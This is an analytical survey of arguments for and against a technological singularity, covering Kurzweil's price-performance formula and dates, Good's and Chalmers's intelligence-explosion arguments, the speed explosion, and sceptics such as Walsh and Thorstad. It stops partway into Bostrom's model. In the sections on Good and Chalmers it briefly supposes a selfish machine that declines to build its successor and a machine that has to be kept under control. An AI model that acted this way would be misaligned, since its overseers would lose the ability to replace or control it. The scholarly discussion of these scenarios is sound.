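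| Year | cps for $1,000 | Doubling time | Kurzweil's milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years | |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years | |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years | |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months | one human brain for $1,000 |
| 2037 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 9 months | one human brain for one cent |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 months | all human brains for $1,000 |

The milestones follow from the formula if one accepts his separate estimate of 10^16 cps for a human brain. One cent is a hundred-thousandth of $1,000, so in 2037 it buys 1.2 × 10^16 cps, again one brain. Ten billion brains total 10^26 cps, which the formula passes shortly before 2049.

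Under Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 buys computing equal to one human brain in 2023 and to all human brains in 2049. If the doubling time had stayed at its value for 2000, those dates would be 2026 and 2066. At the average rate of the twentieth century, a doubling every 25 months, they would be 2046 and 2115. The first milestone therefore mostly needs the pace of the 1990s to last, while the second needs that pace to keep rising for half a century. A later section covers whether the price of computing has followed the formula.

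Kurzweil says that errors of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would move the dates by relatively few years, and his formula supports this. According to the appendix, simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take 10^19 cps, a thousand times his working figure. Using the higher figure delays the date when $1,000 buys the computing capacity of a human brain only from 2023 to about 2032.

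In the 2001 version of the data, the figures for 2000 and later assume the simple calculations used in neural networks, which Kurzweil thought were at least a hundred times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. He estimated that this difference was equal to about six years of progress. The assumption is reasonable for machines meant to imitate brains, but it changes the unit on the axis just where the forecast begins.

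The formula also fits Kurzweil's equations badly, although it has exactly the shape they predict. Its growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, or 1.2% a year, and the equations require spending to grow at that same 1.2%. Kurzweil expected spending to grow far faster, at nearly 10% a year. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of the book's argument by a group that studies AI forecasts, he put annual spending at more than $100 billion in 2005 and $1 trillion by 2030. With that growth, the equations would cut the doubling time from about 14 months in 2005 to six weeks in 2030, while the fitted formula gives ten months for 2030.

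Kurzweil never assigns values to c₁ to c₄, so the mismatch doesn't show in the appendix. The equations can explain why the curve might bend, but he gets the amount of bending, and therefore every date, from the fit. A likely reason for the mismatch is that ten times the spending raises the rate of discovery by much less than ten times. In that case the second feedback loop is real but weaker than in his equations.

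### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Kurzweil gave the date of 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), before he published the equations in the 2005 appendix. In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, he calls it his "consistent date" for a machine that passes a valid Turing test, in which judges question a computer and humans by text and try to tell them apart. He has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules stricter than most versions of the test. Kurzweil holds that a machine that passes has reached human-level intelligence. It would even have to hide some of its abilities, since judges would recognize it as a machine if it solved any mathematical problem at once.

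The formula puts the necessary hardware in 2023, but Kurzweil describes hardware as "a necessary but not sufficient condition". The remaining years to 2029 are for the software, which he expected to get mainly by copying the design of the brain. According to AI Impacts, he argues in the 2005 book that the resolution of brain scanners and the volume of scan data both double every year, and that researchers soon turn the data into working models. He concludes that understanding of the brain also grows exponentially and will be complete enough by the end of the 2020s.

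As AI Impacts has objected, this suggests that software progress is fast in some sense, but doesn't compare it with hardware progress or measure it in years. Even if data doubles every year, we can calculate a date only if we know how much data is enough. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is therefore a judgement about neuroscience, set a few years after a calculated date for hardware.

In 2001 Kurzweil had mentioned another route, in which researchers would train large neural networks to understand language and computers would then read the world's books and journals on their own. This route is closer than brain scanning to how the language models of the 2020s were developed.

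Kurzweil bases his date for the singularity on a comparison of human and machine computing capacity. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he estimated the capacity of all human brains together at 10^26 calculations per second and called it fixed for practical purposes. Machines then had millions of times less capacity, but theirs was growing at a double-exponential rate, so he argued that they must eventually overtake humans.

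AI Impacts traces the book's argument from there to 2045. By the early 2030s, the computers built each year would roughly equal the capacity of all living human brains. Kurzweil declined to call this the singularity because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 cps, about the capacity of all human brains. With a trillion dollars spent on computers each year, the new machines would have a billion times that capacity. Kurzweil decided this would be a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" and set the date of the singularity at 2045.

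AI Impacts find it unclear why anything particular should happen at a factor of a billion, or why a smaller factor wouldn't be disruptive enough. On the fitted formula, with a trillion dollars of spending a year, new computers match all human brains combined in 2026, exceed them a millionfold around 2042 and a billionfold around 2049. The predicted year can therefore shift by more than two decades, depending on how much machine computation counts as a rupture. In 2045 the factor is about 24 million, so that date is slightly early by the book's own threshold of a billion.

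AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil also makes a smaller error. He compares all existing brains with the computers produced in one year, when he should compare them with all computers in use. This changes little, because computers last only a few years.

Kurzweil's idea of the singularity differs somewhat from Vinge's. In 2001 Kurzweil defined it as technological change so fast and deep that it is "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He identified it with the nearly vertical part of the growth curve, but stressed that growth rates stay finite and that the break exists only from our present, limited point of view. He also expected people to take part in it by merging with their machines, which would let them understand what was happening, and he thought the resulting intelligence would still be a human civilisation. He believed that even unenhanced people could already say meaningful things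 about life after the singularity, which Vinge had mostly denied.

### What he has kept and what he has changed

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil now makes the merger central to his definition. He describes people expanding their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, which multiplies their natural computing power millions of times, and writes, "This event is what I mean by the Singularity." He still uses the word as a metaphor, keeps his predicted dates of 2029 and 2045, and says that events are on schedule.

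He supports the nearer date partly by noting that other forecasters have moved toward it. In a 2018 survey, AI experts predicted human-level machine intelligence around 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus matched his date of 2029, and it later dipped as low as 2026, which he jokes put him among the slow forecasters. The shift counts in his favour as a forecaster of AI, but it is little evidence for the law of accelerating returns, since the forecasters were responding to the abilities of language models and not to the price of chips.

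Kurzweil's account of chip prices is more modest than it was. His new chart runs from 1939, when the era of programmable computers began, to 2023. He describes its line as "roughly straight", as the simpler of his two models predicts. He gives a doubling time of about 16 months, longer than the 12 he reported in 2001. He calculates that a dollar in 2023 bought 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005 and 1.6 trillion times as much as in 1959. These figures imply that computing per dollar doubled about every 20 months from 1959 to 2005 and about every 16 months after that. The growth still accelerates, but much less than in the formula, where the doubling time falls from 24 months in 1959 to 11 in 2023.

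Kurzweil nevertheless writes that in the early 2020s people entered the "sharply steepening part" of the exponential curve. The "knee" of an exponential, where it seems to turn sharply upward, depends on the scale of the axis, and his new chart gives no reason to single out the 2020s.

Kurzweil also now expects a smaller change. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay critical of his confidence, quotes his earlier statement that by 2045 people would multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines. In the 2024 book the figure is "many millions-fold". On the 2005 formula, a threshold a thousand times lower would be reached about seven years sooner. Keeping the date while lowering the threshold makes sense if he now expects slower growth than the formula gives. It also suggests that he is more committed to 2045 than to the calculation that first produced it.

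Reports from 2026 show no further change in the dates. In September, the Hungarian news site ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reported that Kurzweil still expected human-level AI around 2029 and a millionfold gain in intelligence by 2045 from tiny robots that enter the brain through its capillaries. The report draws heavily on his 2024 book, so it is weak evidence of new thinking. In November, he spoke about merging with AI in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) but gave no dates. The article identifies him as an adviser to Subsense, which develops brain-computer interfaces. He said that putting language and purpose into a machine has "already been done", and that this is a way for people to expand who they are, which will continue exponentially.

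## Good and Chalmers: machines that design better machines

The statistician I. J. Good argued for runaway progress on the grounds that designing machines takes intelligence. A machine more intelligent than its designers should be able to design one better than itself, and that machine can do the same. This argument doesn't depend on the price of computing, as Kurzweil's dates do, or on people being unable to foresee what superhuman minds will do, as Vinge's conclusion does.

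### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine is by definition a better designer than any human. Good inferred that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

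Good (1959) had already written, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that an "explosion" would clearly occur once people could use a good enough machine to design a better one. He added that it could lead to utopia or to human extinction, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how people might build the first such machine. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and for a small percentage more they could build "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By "explosive" he meant only that science would advance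 far faster than ever before, so his argument does not involve anything becoming infinite.

The step from baby to Newton assumes that the human range is narrow, so a machine that reaches the bottom soon reaches the top. Good relied on the same assumption in 1965, when he conceded that a machine of ordinary intelligence would not be worth its cost but thought that one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and an ultraintelligent machine would be worth far more. His cost ratios were guesses, and he had no machine to test them on.

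Good himself saw several of the difficulties. A selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, perhaps by growing larger. Very large brains, real or artificial, might be impossible to organise, as some businesses and countries are. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling. Good thought it "odds on" that there was none, but if there was, he put his hopes in specially bred human geniuses. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time.

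In 1962 Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to a passage on the website organism.earth. Both forecasts failed, but they were about how soon people could build the first machine, so their failure is little evidence about what that machine would do next. Good expected the first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Later machines would have ultraintelligent designers, and he declined to guess what principles those designers would use. So he shared some of Vinge's doubts about prediction, though in his argument they are a conclusion rather than a premise.

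### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, restated the argument with explicit premises, so that opponents would have to say which one they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

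1. People will build AI before long, unless a defeater intervenes.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again on that condition.

Together, the premises imply that superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries unless a defeater intervenes. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a ban would count. The definition has to be narrow because adding "unless something prevents it" would make any prediction true.

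For premise 1, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave intelligently. He also argues that if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people should be able to produce it much faster. He acknowledges that evolution may have needed an enormously complex history or a great deal of luck, which makes the evolutionary argument weaker on timing.

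Vinge thought there might be no singularity if Penrose or Searle was right about machine minds. Chalmers thinks neither objection rules one out. Penrose holds that the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but Chalmers replies that engineers could in principle build a machine that uses the same physical processes. To avoid Searle's objection, Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, since machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. He takes most seriously the objection that something nonphysical helps to run the brain, but he sees little evidence for it.

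Chalmers considered hardware trends a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive, because he thought the main obstacle was software. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because parents can't get cleverer children by getting better at reproducing. Programs and learning algorithms usually can be improved. Brain simulation may not be extendible, since a more accurate copy of a brain is still only as clever as the original. Chalmers's first argument for premise 1 relies on brain simulation, so it leads to AI by a method that may stop at the human level. He replies that simulated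 brains, running fast or in large groups, would help researchers find a method that goes further.

### How much better each machine must be

Premise 3 is Good's step. Suppose greater intelligence always makes a better designer. The first AI+ can then design a machine better than any that humans could design. Humans designed the first AI+, so the new machine is better than its creator. The same reasoning applies to every later machine. This gives an endless series of improvements, which could be large or small.

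Chalmers fills the gap with a *proportionality thesis*, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. For example, a designer with 1.1 times the intelligence of another can create machines at least 1.1 times as intelligent as the best the other can create. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one at least 1.21 times as intelligent as a human. After *n* generations, the machines are at least 1.1^n times as intelligent as a human, which is more than 100 times by the forty-ninth generation.

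In Chalmers's example of how the thesis could fail, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series is more intelligent than its creator, but none is more than about 21% above the starting point. Even gains that add up without limit may be useless in practice. If the gains were 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, with the nth gain equal to 10% divided by n, intelligence would eventually pass any level, but a hundredfold increase would take about 6 × 10^19 generations.

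Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says the fairly small difference in their design ability was the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". But Turing and the average person faced the same unsolved problem, whereas the thesis concerns a sequence of designers, each of whom has to improve a machine after the previous designer has made the easier improvements. Walsh and the philosopher David Thorstad dispute the thesis.

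The thesis also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, as with chess ratings. Chalmers admits that if the argument works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts it to measures that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence. This restriction is reasonable, but ordinary judgements don't settle whether one mind is 10% more intelligent than another.

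So Chalmers offers a version of the argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It requires one ability, such as programming, in which better systems can create proportionately better systems. Improvements in that ability must also come with improvements in others that people care about, such as reasoning. The growth needs only one suitable type of machine and enough generations, so it doesn't have to continue forever. This version is more useful because programming ability is easier to test than general intelligence.

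### What could stop the process

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three kinds. One kind, structural obstacles, would prevent any ability from amplifying itself. Humans might be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, they might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or the gains might shrink from one generation to the next. He finds it unlikely that evolution happened to stop near an upper limit, and he regards shrinking gains as the most serious worry of this kind. A process of small improvements could also get stuck at a point where every small change makes the design worse, but designers, unlike evolution, can sometimes foresee a better design that small improvements wouldn't reach and build it directly.

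Correlation obstacles arise if one ability grows explosively without similar growth in others. Machines might become ever better programmers without getting better at science or at making peace. Chalmers considers this an open question. He adds that a machine that lacks an ability might still be good at building other machines that have it.

The defeaters, or manifestation obstacles, include disasters, shortages of energy or money, and human decisions that could halt the work. Machines might also decline to build successors, as Good's selfish machine did. Chalmers thinks a lack of will or active prevention is most likely to stop an intelligence explosion, but he doubts that prevention could last indefinitely. When he discussed the subject at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the government would not block such research because a foreign power might then succeed first.

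This makes his conclusion weaker than it first sounds. He argues only that intelligent systems will have the capacity to produce superintelligence, so a worldwide decision not to build it would not refute his argument. Shortages are harder to classify, as he notes. If a very able machine can't get enough chips to test its designs, one can say that circumstances prevented it from using its capacity, in which case the argument survives, or that it never had the capacity, in which case the argument fails.

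### The speed explosion

The proportionality thesis doesn't include a timescale, so to justify "soon after", Chalmers adds the claim that the machines will run on hardware much faster than the brain. Fast hardware is enough for this, even if it stops improving. A separate argument, which derives a true mathematical singularity from a hardware trend, requires continued improvement.

If computing speed doubles every two years because each doubling takes researchers two years of work, then AI researchers as capable as humans, running on the computers they improve, would finish their first doubling in two calendar years. They would then think twice as fast, so the next two years of work would take one year, and later doublings would take six months, three months and so on. The times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published this argument in 1985, and Yudkowsky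 wrote a short version in 1996. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) presents it as the most compelling argument for a singularity.

At each upgrade, *t* years after the start, the researchers run at 4/(4 − t) times human speed, which becomes infinite at t = 4. If they worked at a constant speed, a fixed amount of work per doubling would give exponential growth. Because they also work faster after each upgrade, the growth is hyperbolic, with an exponent of 2. Hutter remarks that Moore's law would then imply its own breakdown, through an enormous acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

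The argument assumes that machines do all the research, and AI developers now try to measure how much of it machines do. It also assumes that every part of the work speeds up with the computers, so the twentieth doubling takes two minutes, including making and installing the chips. Chipmaking and physical experiments may not speed up this way. Suppose that a tenth of the original two-year cycle, or 0.2 years, stays fixed while the other 1.8 years shrink as before.

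| Doubling | Speed reached | Years it takes, all work speeds up | Years elapsed | Years it takes, 0.2 years fixed | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 4 times | 1 | 3 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 3rd | 8 times | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.65 | 3.75 |
| 5th | 32 times | 0.125 | 3.88 | 0.31 | 4.49 |
| 10th | about 1,000 times | 0.004 | 4.00 | 0.204 | 5.60 |
| 20th | about 1 million times | 0.000004 | 4.00 | 0.200 | 7.60 |

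With the fixed part, no doubling takes less than 0.2 years, so speed stays finite at every date. The growth settles into an ordinary exponential with five doublings a year. A thousandfold increase takes 5.6 years, compared with twenty at the original pace. If half of each cycle could not be sped up, it would take twelve years. Any fixed part keeps speed finite, but its size greatly affects how quickly speed grows.

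Hutter grants that real factories would have to make the hardware, but he expects the machines to design better factory equipment too. If this shortened the fixed part by 20% every cycle, all the doublings would again fit into a finite time, about 4.6 years. The bottleneck therefore prevents a singularity only if some steps have a minimum duration that no redesign can remove. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent a strict singularity anyway, though today's computers are very far from the limits those laws set.

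Each doubling might also need more thought than the one before. If it needed twice as much, the faster researchers would still take two calendar years over each doubling. If it needed one and a half times as much, all the doublings would still happen within eight years.

### What speed and intelligence need from each other

Chalmers treats the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion as independent because he doesn't count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. Researchers of ordinary human ability could go through a speed explosion without becoming more intelligent. Machines could also become steadily more intelligent while each generation took as long to design as the last. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last and took two years to design, a hundredfold increase would take 98 years.

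A speed explosion alone produces what Vinge called weak superhumanity, minds that think as humans do but faster. Hutter expects people watching from outside to record events and study them in slow motion, falling further behind until their recording equipment can no longer keep up. They would fall behind for lack of time, but Vinge's conclusion requires minds that people couldn't follow even if they had enough time. An intelligence explosion is meant to produce such minds. Chalmers includes this gap in his definition of AI++ by comparing it to the gap between humans and mice, but a machine that scored a hundred times higher than humans on some measure of ability wouldn't necessarily be that far beyond them.

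Increasing speed makes an intelligence explosion sudden. If the first generation takes two years, and each generation is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast as the last, infinitely many generations fit into four years, and intelligence and speed both pass every finite level. If a tenth of the original cycle can't be shortened, a hundredfold increase in intelligence takes 13.4 years, compared with 98 at constant speed. Vinge's conclusion doesn't strictly need this suddenness, since he also counted slow transitions as the singularity.

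Chalmers also argues that even if gains in intelligence shrink, a limited gain combined with a large increase in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. In his example, where each gain is half the previous one, the resulting minds would be about 21% more intelligent than people and perhaps millions of times faster. In Vinge's terms, that is closer to weak superhumanity than to strong.

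## The sceptics: faster computers need not bring runaway intelligence

Many sceptics accept that machines will become more intelligent than people. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, predicted in 2016 that superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away, which is soon after Kurzweil's date for the singularity. He rejects only the idea of a runaway, in which a machine redesigns itself and its intelligence grows exponentially until it passes ours by orders of magnitude. Without a runaway, he says, we might have to program much of the superhuman intelligence "painfully ourselves", and the effects on society might be less dramatic than either optimists or pessimists expect.

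Walsh gives six arguments. Parts of them describe AI as it was in 2016, while others would apply to any AI.

### Speed without new abilities

The first argument, from Walsh, uses Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster. Walsh writes that such a dog is still unlikely to play chess, so faster chips do not necessarily mean greater intelligence. He adds that human intelligence depends on many years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not be able to replace.

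The psychologist Steven Pinker told IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity. He argued that being able to imagine a future doesn't make it likely, since the domed cities, jet packs and nuclear-powered cars predicted in his childhood never arrived. He added that processing power is "not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". The first point counts against anyone whose only evidence is a vivid scenario, but it doesn't identify a false premise in Good's or Chalmers's argument. The second is correct, but the singularity's main defenders already accept it. Kurzweil calls hardware necessary but not sufficient, and Vinge himself questioned whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would ever reach human insight.

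The dog argument therefore counts against a speed explosion as a route to strong superhumanity, and no advance in AI can change that. But it describes machine learning poorly. Speeding up a dog doesn't change its brain, whereas extra computing power lets engineers build a larger neural network and train it for longer, which produces a different mind. In his own paper, Walsh says the recent gains in speech recognition and computer vision came largely from larger data sets and deeper networks, which need more processing power.

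### Whether the human level is a threshold

Walsh's second argument is about when a runaway is supposed to start. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that machines and humans would probably be roughly matched for only a brief period before the machines pulled ahead. Chalmers's second premise, that AI+ follows soon after AI, is similar. Walsh objects that human intelligence is only one part of a spectrum running from cockroaches through mice to people, and that nobody says whether the machine has to pass the average person or the cleverest one. Copernicus and Darwin showed that we are less special than we had thought, and Walsh expects AI to show this again.

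One answer is that humans are the only animals able to design new intelligence. Walsh calls this circular because it assumes that we are clever enough to build a machine that can set off runaway intelligence. But he expects people to build superhuman machines, so his remaining objection is that even those machines might not be clever enough to set it off.

The human level also matters because humans do AI research, and machines may become better at it than they are. Walsh allows that some such tipping point may exist. But his objection shows that the human level is not special in itself, and that Bostrom's "brief" period needs a separate argument.

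Walsh considers the third argument one of the strongest. He says believers in a runaway confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to improve at it. Chalmers had written that if people produce human-level AI by machine learning, they will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and so reach AI+. Walsh sees no reason to expect this. Progress on learning algorithms had been neither especially rapid nor easy, and an algorithm's performance on a task often stops improving however much it is tuned. A system that learns to understand text doesn't also learn how to build a better learning system. "The deep learning algorithms have not improved themselves", he wrote, and human researchers had worked hard for every improvement.

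He finds the same pattern in people, who can learn a new task much more easily than they can learn to learn better. Scores on intelligence tests rose over the last century (the "Flynn effect"), but only slowly.

This argument has weakened over time more than Walsh's others. AI systems did very little AI research in 2016, but now they write code and run experiments for the companies that develop them. A later section covers how much this speeds up progress. Walsh's distinction is still a useful warning that a system can be excellent at mathematics and poor at research. But improving a learning algorithm is also a task that developers can train systems to do. The comparison with people seems weak too, since people can't rewrite their own brains or test a change on a copy first.

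### When each improvement is harder than the last

Walsh uses his fourth argument, diminishing returns, to challenge Chalmers's proportionality thesis. AI researchers have often made easy gains early in a project and then struggled. A machine might improve itself an infinite number of times and still gain little. If each gain is half the previous one, Walsh says, the machine never more than doubles its original intelligence.

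His figure depends on the size of the first gain. If that gain is *g* and each later one is a fraction *r* of the gain before it, all the gains add up to *g*/(1 − *r*). When each gain is 50% of the last, the machine approaches double its starting level only if the first gain is half of that level. With the same first gain, the limit rises to six times the starting level if each gain is 90% of the last, and to 51 times at 99%. Returns diminish in all three cases, but the last would be hard to tell from an explosion for a long time. The arithmetic holds for any AI, but it can't settle the matter without a measurement of *r*.

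Returns might also shrink because the subject gets harder. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves called this the *complexity brake* in "The Singularity Isn't Near", an October 2011 essay for MIT Technology Review. In extracts quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, an online argument map, they say that researchers who go deeper into a natural system need more specialised knowledge and must keep extending their theories in more complicated ways, and that conceptual breakthroughs don't arrive on schedule.

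Allen and Greaves disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045, but thought a singularity might happen after a very long time. They argued that running existing software faster would not be enough. People would need smarter software, and to write it they would first need a scientific understanding of human cognition, which had barely begun. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists duplicating brains and creating something equivalent from scratch as two other routes that their argument has to address.

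Kurzweil answered in the same magazine. According to *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he began by complaining that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near* and cited only the 2001 essay. A blog post, *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), reprints much of the exchange. Allen and Greaves had said that laws such as Kurzweil's "will work until they don't", because they are only assertions about past rates of progress. Kurzweil repeated his argument that new technologies replace exhausted ones, and compared his law to those of thermodynamics. He said the overall trend of research is highly predictable even though individual projects are not, just as the behaviour of a gas is predictable even though nobody can predict the path of one particle.

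Kurzweil's comparison with gases explains why a trend might be smooth, since the luck of individual projects averages out. Physicists can derive the gas laws from how particles move, but Kurzweil has no similar derivation from how researchers work. The analogy therefore gives no reason why the trend should be exponential or should continue.

Kurzweil's reply about the brain is better. He took Allen to be saying that every neural circuit is unique, which would mean the brain's design fills hundreds of trillions of bytes. The genome has only tens of millions of bytes of design information for a brain with about 100 trillion connections, so most of the structure must be repetition. He granted that experience adds a great deal of information, but said AI systems can learn too. This shows that the design is short, but it may still be hard to find. The blog's author, who mostly sided with Allen,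 thought Kurzweil was arguing that people will solve all future problems because they have solved past ones.

Later progress in software has counted against Allen and Greaves. Developers built the language models of the 2020s by training large networks on text, without first getting a scientific account of cognition. This approach is closest to building something from scratch. Kurzweil was also partly wrong, because he expected to rely mainly on the brain's design, though he pointed out in 2011 that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into the brain. The complexity brake doesn't depend on neuroscience, since AI research could also become harder as it advances.

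### Ceilings

Walsh's fifth argument is that intelligence may have limits. Some limits are physical, such as the speed of light. Others might emerge from complexity, as with Dunbar's number. Researchers infer from the brain and group sizes of primates that humans can maintain at most 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are near the limit of intelligence, or that the limit is far above us.

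An upper limit on intelligence would prevent an intelligence explosion only if it were fairly low. Any limit would rule out intelligence that grows forever, but few defenders of the singularity claim that this will happen. Hutter uses the term *intelligence singularity* only for infinite intelligence in finite time, which any limit would also rule out.

The sixth argument comes from the theory of computation. For some problems, the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that even exponential improvement in computers hardly helps. Suppose a program has to check every possible order of a list. A list of 20 items has about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, and a computer a million times faster could handle only 24 items in the same time. Other problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve them in every case, however fast the computer. Walsh concedes that these results are mostly about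 the worst case, and that AI programs usually rely on rules of thumb that work well enough in practice, but he replies that such rules have limits too.

This is true of every possible machine, but humans can't solve these problems either. A machine could be far more intelligent than we are within the same mathematical limits. The argument counts against a runaway only if designing better AI is one of these intractable problems, and Walsh doesn't show that it is.

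Later reviewers took Walsh's six arguments seriously but did not accept his overall verdict. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) examined all six and reached similar conclusions, but put more weight on the probability that a singularity will happen. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) repeated several of the objections but still called it a distinct possibility that people will create general AI within a few decades and that it will quickly overtake them.

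### Thorstad on sustained acceleration

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case against runaway growth in machine intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will then grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control our future.

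He points out that exponential growth often isn't fast enough for this. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. Most authors therefore assume faster growth, usually hyperbolic. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad adds that fast growth often doesn't last. The world's population grew fast, for example, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

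The first of Thorstad's five reasons for doubt is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, so this reason will mostly persuade people who already find a runaway improbable. Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the working paper (2022) and "undersupported" in the published abstract. The later word suits his argument better, because much of it is about who has the burden of proof.

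The second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. He cites falling research productivity in medicine, farming and chipmaking. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove the difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself. This seems right however good AI becomes. But better researchers can still make discoveries faster for a while, even as ideas get harder to find, so the outcome depends on whether their ability or the difficulty grows more quickly.

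Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If programmers can shorten nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time but not the rest, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. He concludes that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion. That is too strong for the research cycle, because growth in the speed explosion still settled at ten times its original pace when a tenth of the original cycle time could not be shortened. His fourth reason is that physical constraints, such as energy and the size of atoms, will slow growth.

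The fifth is that performance has risen more slowly than hardware. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey in which Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In all five, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvement. He also notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen at the same rate, computers would be 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, which he thinks few readers will believe.

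If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, hardware must grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially. Kurzweil's double exponential would be enough, because its logarithm is an ordinary exponential. But with the coefficients of his 2005 formula, intelligence measured this way would double only about every 57 years.

The evidence from games depends on the scale, though, because linear gains in Elo are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to find measures that show consistent exponential gains, and the odds of winning at chess are such a measure. They may not be the right measure of intelligence, but he gives no reason to prefer Elo. A score with a maximum, such as the share of problems solved, can't grow exponentially for long, however fast intelligence grows. His data refute the idea that a chart of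 computing power is also a chart of intelligence, but they don't show how fast intelligence has grown.

### Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments under examination

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. A sceptic can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. The thesis has to hold over dozens of generations, and one early case is weak evidence about the later ones.

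Thorstad also says that Chalmers switches between intelligence and the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they couldn't have designed a computer. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but the example would then fail, because Turing's machines designed nothing and his own advantage as a designer was not small. These objections don't depend on the state of AI. They leave the thesis with little support but don't show that it is false.

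Bostrom's argument is more explicit. He divides the design effort that goes into a system, its *optimisation power*, by its *recalcitrance*, the effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

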